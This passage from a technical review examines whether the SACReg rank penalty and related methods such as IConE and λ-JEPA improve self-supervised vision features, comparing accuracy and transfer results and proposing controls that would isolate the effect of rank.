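They also average the features of all the views of an image before computing the covariance, so that the penalty encourages differences between images and not between views. A batch of 128 images cannot span 384 dimensions, so each step uses a random 128-dimensional slice of the features and adds the stored averages of 384 earlier images, for 512 images in total.

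A penalty like SACReg can raise the rank whether or not the task needs it. Demirel and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 50 hidden units to reproduce a function computed by a network with only three, and SACReg raised the effective rank of the hidden layer at every starting scale they tried. So a higher rank after adding SACReg shows that the penalty works as designed, but only accuracy can show whether the extra directions are useful.

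### The same penalty in six training methods

In the cleanest test, Demirel and colleagues applied the SACReg penalty to the backbone features of six methods (SimCLR, BYOL, DINO, VICReg, LeJEPA and VISReg) and left everything else unchanged. They trained a small vision transformer with each method for 100 epochs on the 100-class ImageNet subset, with and without the penalty, and averaged the results over three runs.

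The penalty clearly raised the backbone's RankMe and nearest-neighbour accuracy in every method. Linear probe accuracy also improved, though only slightly for VICReg. The projector output changed much less than the backbone features. SimCLR's gains are the most direct evidence that a contrastive network can benefit from higher backbone rank. However, the accuracies were measured on the dataset used in training, so they do not show that the features transfer better.

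The penalty can also hurt accuracy. Demirel and colleagues set its strength with one rule for all the methods, so that it supplied about 6% of the gradient reaching the backbone, measured by size. In DINO this strength lowered both accuracies. They then tried three smaller values and kept the smallest, about 1/26 of the original, because it scored best on a probe. They do not report the rank at the larger strength, so the harm in DINO could have come from too much rank or from some other effect of the penalty.

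Some of the gains could come from the shape of the features rather than from new information. SACReg also removes the shared offset that makes the feature vectors of different images point the same way, which could by itself help a nearest-neighbour classifier based on cosine similarity. A comparison on LeJEPA makes that explanation less likely. When Demirel and colleagues applied LeJEPA's own regulariser to the backbone, it removed the offset but barely raised RankMe, and accuracy fell from 60.4% to 58.9% with a linear probe and from 52.4% to 48.1% with a nearest-neighbour classifier. This suggests that not just any regulariser on the backbone will help, and that the gains may depend on controlling the spectrum. But the comparison tested only one alternative regulariser at one strength, and that regulariser also made views of the same image less alike, lowering their cosine similarity from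 0.96 to 0.73.

Demirel and colleagues also measured what the extra directions contain. For each class, they fitted a linear prediction of whether an image belongs to it, based on the image's average features over many views. The error of the best linear prediction from a single view is then

$$d^2 + a^\top \Theta (I + \Theta)^{-1} a$$

Here $d^2$ is the error that remains even with the average features, and $a$ holds the prediction weights. The matrix $\Theta$ compares the variation between views of one image with the variation between images. The second term is the extra error caused by the difference between a single view and the image's average.

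In all six methods, SACReg lowered the first term and raised the second, averaged over the classes. This change can still reduce the total error. In one dimension, suppose that $d^2$ and the squared weight are both 0.5 and views vary a tenth as much as images do. The total error is then about 0.55. If $d^2$ falls to 0.4, the squared weight rises to 0.6 and the views vary twice as much as before, the total falls to 0.5.

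This result complicates the claim that higher rank causes the gains, because the penalty also separated the classes better and made the features more sensitive to augmentation. The extra sensitivity means that the gains did not come from stronger invariance. AnInfoNCE also recovered information about the augmentations but, unlike SACReg, made the classes harder to read from the features.

Almpanakis and Kreshuk prevent collapse in the backbone without a projector, and their results show that comparing whole methods reveals little about rank. Their method, IConE, stores a trainable anchor vector for every training image, pushes all the anchors apart and pulls each view towards its image's anchor. It therefore works with very small batches, which large medical scans often require. On 3D scans with batches of four images, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 63.6% with IConE, 55.8% with DINO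 (the best rival) and 49.9% with SimCLR.

Effective rank and accuracy rose together across these methods. But on 2D medical images, VICReg was more accurate than IConE at larger batch sizes, even though IConE had a much higher RankMe than every other method at all batch sizes. Replacing the rule that spreads IConE's anchors with one from VICReg or LeJEPA changed accuracy by only about one to two points. IConE's advantage in small batches may come mainly from comparing each image with the whole dataset, which also raises the rank.

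### Transfer to other datasets

Demirel and colleagues built a complete training method, λ-JEPA, from a term that pulls views together and two SACReg penalties, one on the projector output and one on the backbone features. They trained small and base vision transformers (ViT-S and ViT-B) on the full ImageNet and fitted linear probes on eight other datasets: textures, aircraft, cars, flowers, food, pets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the average accuracy. iBOT, one of the methods compared, extends DINO by also predicting hidden patches of the image.

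| Method | ViT-S, 100 epochs | ViT-B, 100 epochs | ViT-S, longer training | ViT-B, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 68.7% | 74.2% | 71.9% (300 epochs) | 75.2% (300) |
| VISReg | not reported | 76.4% | not reported | 79.1% (400) |
| DINO | 75.7% | 78.3% | 79.4% (300) | 79.3% (300), 83.1% (400) |
| iBOT | 75.9% | 80.7% | 79.5% (300) | 82.3% (300), 83.2% (400) |
| λ-JEPA | 77.6% | 80.9% | 79.3% (400) | 82.0% (400) |

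At 100 epochs, λ-JEPA had the highest average at both model sizes and beat LeJEPA by 8.9 points with ViT-S. Its lead over iBOT and DINO disappeared with longer training. With ViT-B, iBOT was ahead after 300 epochs, and both iBOT and DINO were ahead after 400. Neither method applies an explicit rank penalty to its backbone, so a network can transfer at least as well without one. The contrastive method MoCo v3 also reached 80.5% with ViT-B after 300 epochs, higher than LeJEPA and VISReg, which explicitly regularise the projector output.

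Much of λ-JEPA's advantage comes from one dataset. On Cars, the ViT-S version scored 62.5%, compared with 43.4% for LeJEPA and 57.0% for DINO. On food and textures, its lead over LeJEPA was less than two points. With ViT-B at 100 epochs, λ-JEPA beat iBOT by 0.2 points on average over the eight datasets but trailed it by about 0.3 points without Cars. Extra directions might help most on cars and aircraft, which require telling similar vehicle models apart, but λ-JEPA was behind iBOT on aircraft.

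The comparison with LeJEPA also does not isolate the effect of the backbone penalty, because λ-JEPA uses a different penalty on the projector output and a different mix of views and loss weights. The backbone penalty supplied only about 2% of the training signal by gradient size, while the projector penalty supplied 54%. The LeJEPA, DINO and iBOT networks for 100 and 300 epochs came from a public collection whose documentation lists 1.45 million training images, compared with 1.28 million in standard ImageNet. The extra images, if they mattered, would favour these networks. Demirel and colleagues did not adjust λ-JEPA's settings for the longer runs, so better tuning might improve its results there.

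The transfer probe uses the joined summary vectors of the last four transformer blocks, but SACReg's penalty acts only on the final one. The reported score is the best test accuracy over 13 learning rates, which inflates every method's result, though not necessarily by the same amount. The probes therefore measure the whole training method reasonably well, but they are a less precise test of whether a higher-rank final layer transfers better.

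Results on video are also mixed. Demirel and colleagues replaced the loss in LeVJEPA, a video counterpart of LeJEPA, with their own and kept the rest of the training the same. After 1,085 epochs, their ViT-B version scored 48.3% on Something-Something-v2, a dataset of actions that depend on the order of movements, against 40.4% for LeVJEPA. On ImageNet photographs it scored 57.1% against 61.0%, although it had led by 2.2 points after 240 epochs. On the action dataset Kinetics-400, it scored 45.7% with the summary vector that SACReg regularises and 43.4% with an average over all the image patches. LeVJEPA scored 44.6% with such an average, so the ranking on this dataset depends on which features the probe uses.

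### Controls that would isolate rank

The most important missing run is λ-JEPA on the full ImageNet with the backbone penalty removed and everything else unchanged, followed by the same eight transfer tests. Demirel and colleagues made this comparison only on the 100-class subset, where they didn't test transfer to other datasets. Without the full ImageNet run, we can't tell how much of the 8.9-point gain over LeJEPA comes from a higher-rank backbone. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would also help, since the transfer tables show no spread and several leads are smaller than a point.

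Another useful control is to raise the rank after training. Whitening, which multiplies the features by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, sets every nonzero eigenvalue to 1 and so gives the highest effective rank the features allow. A linear probe with no limit on its weights would fit the whitened features exactly as well as the originals. If whitening an ordinary network's features matched the gains from SACReg under a nearest-neighbour classifier, those gains would come from rescaling weak directions; otherwise, SACReg's penalty must have changed what the backbone learned. The linear probe on the ImageNet subset had almost no penalty on its weights, so the gains there probably reflect new or more accessible information and not just rescaling.

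Varying the strength of the penalty would show whether transfer keeps improving as rank rises or peaks well before the features become isotropic. The drop in DINO's accuracy at the original strength suggests a peak for that method, and the preference for $\alpha = 0.1$ in the last-layer experiments also suggests a peak, but neither study reports both rank and transfer at several strengths. The experiment should also include a penalty that fills the empty directions with variation unrelated to the image. This penalty would raise RankMe as much as SACReg does, so it would also improve transfer if higher rank were beneficial in itself.

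Similar tests are needed for contrastive training. Of the six methods Demirel and colleagues modified, only SimCLR is contrastive, and they tested it only on the dataset it was trained on. The variational and last-layer penalties have been applied to contrastive networks, but they too were evaluated only on the dataset used for training. None of these experiments raised the backbone rank of a contrastive image-text model, the kind engineers now use most.
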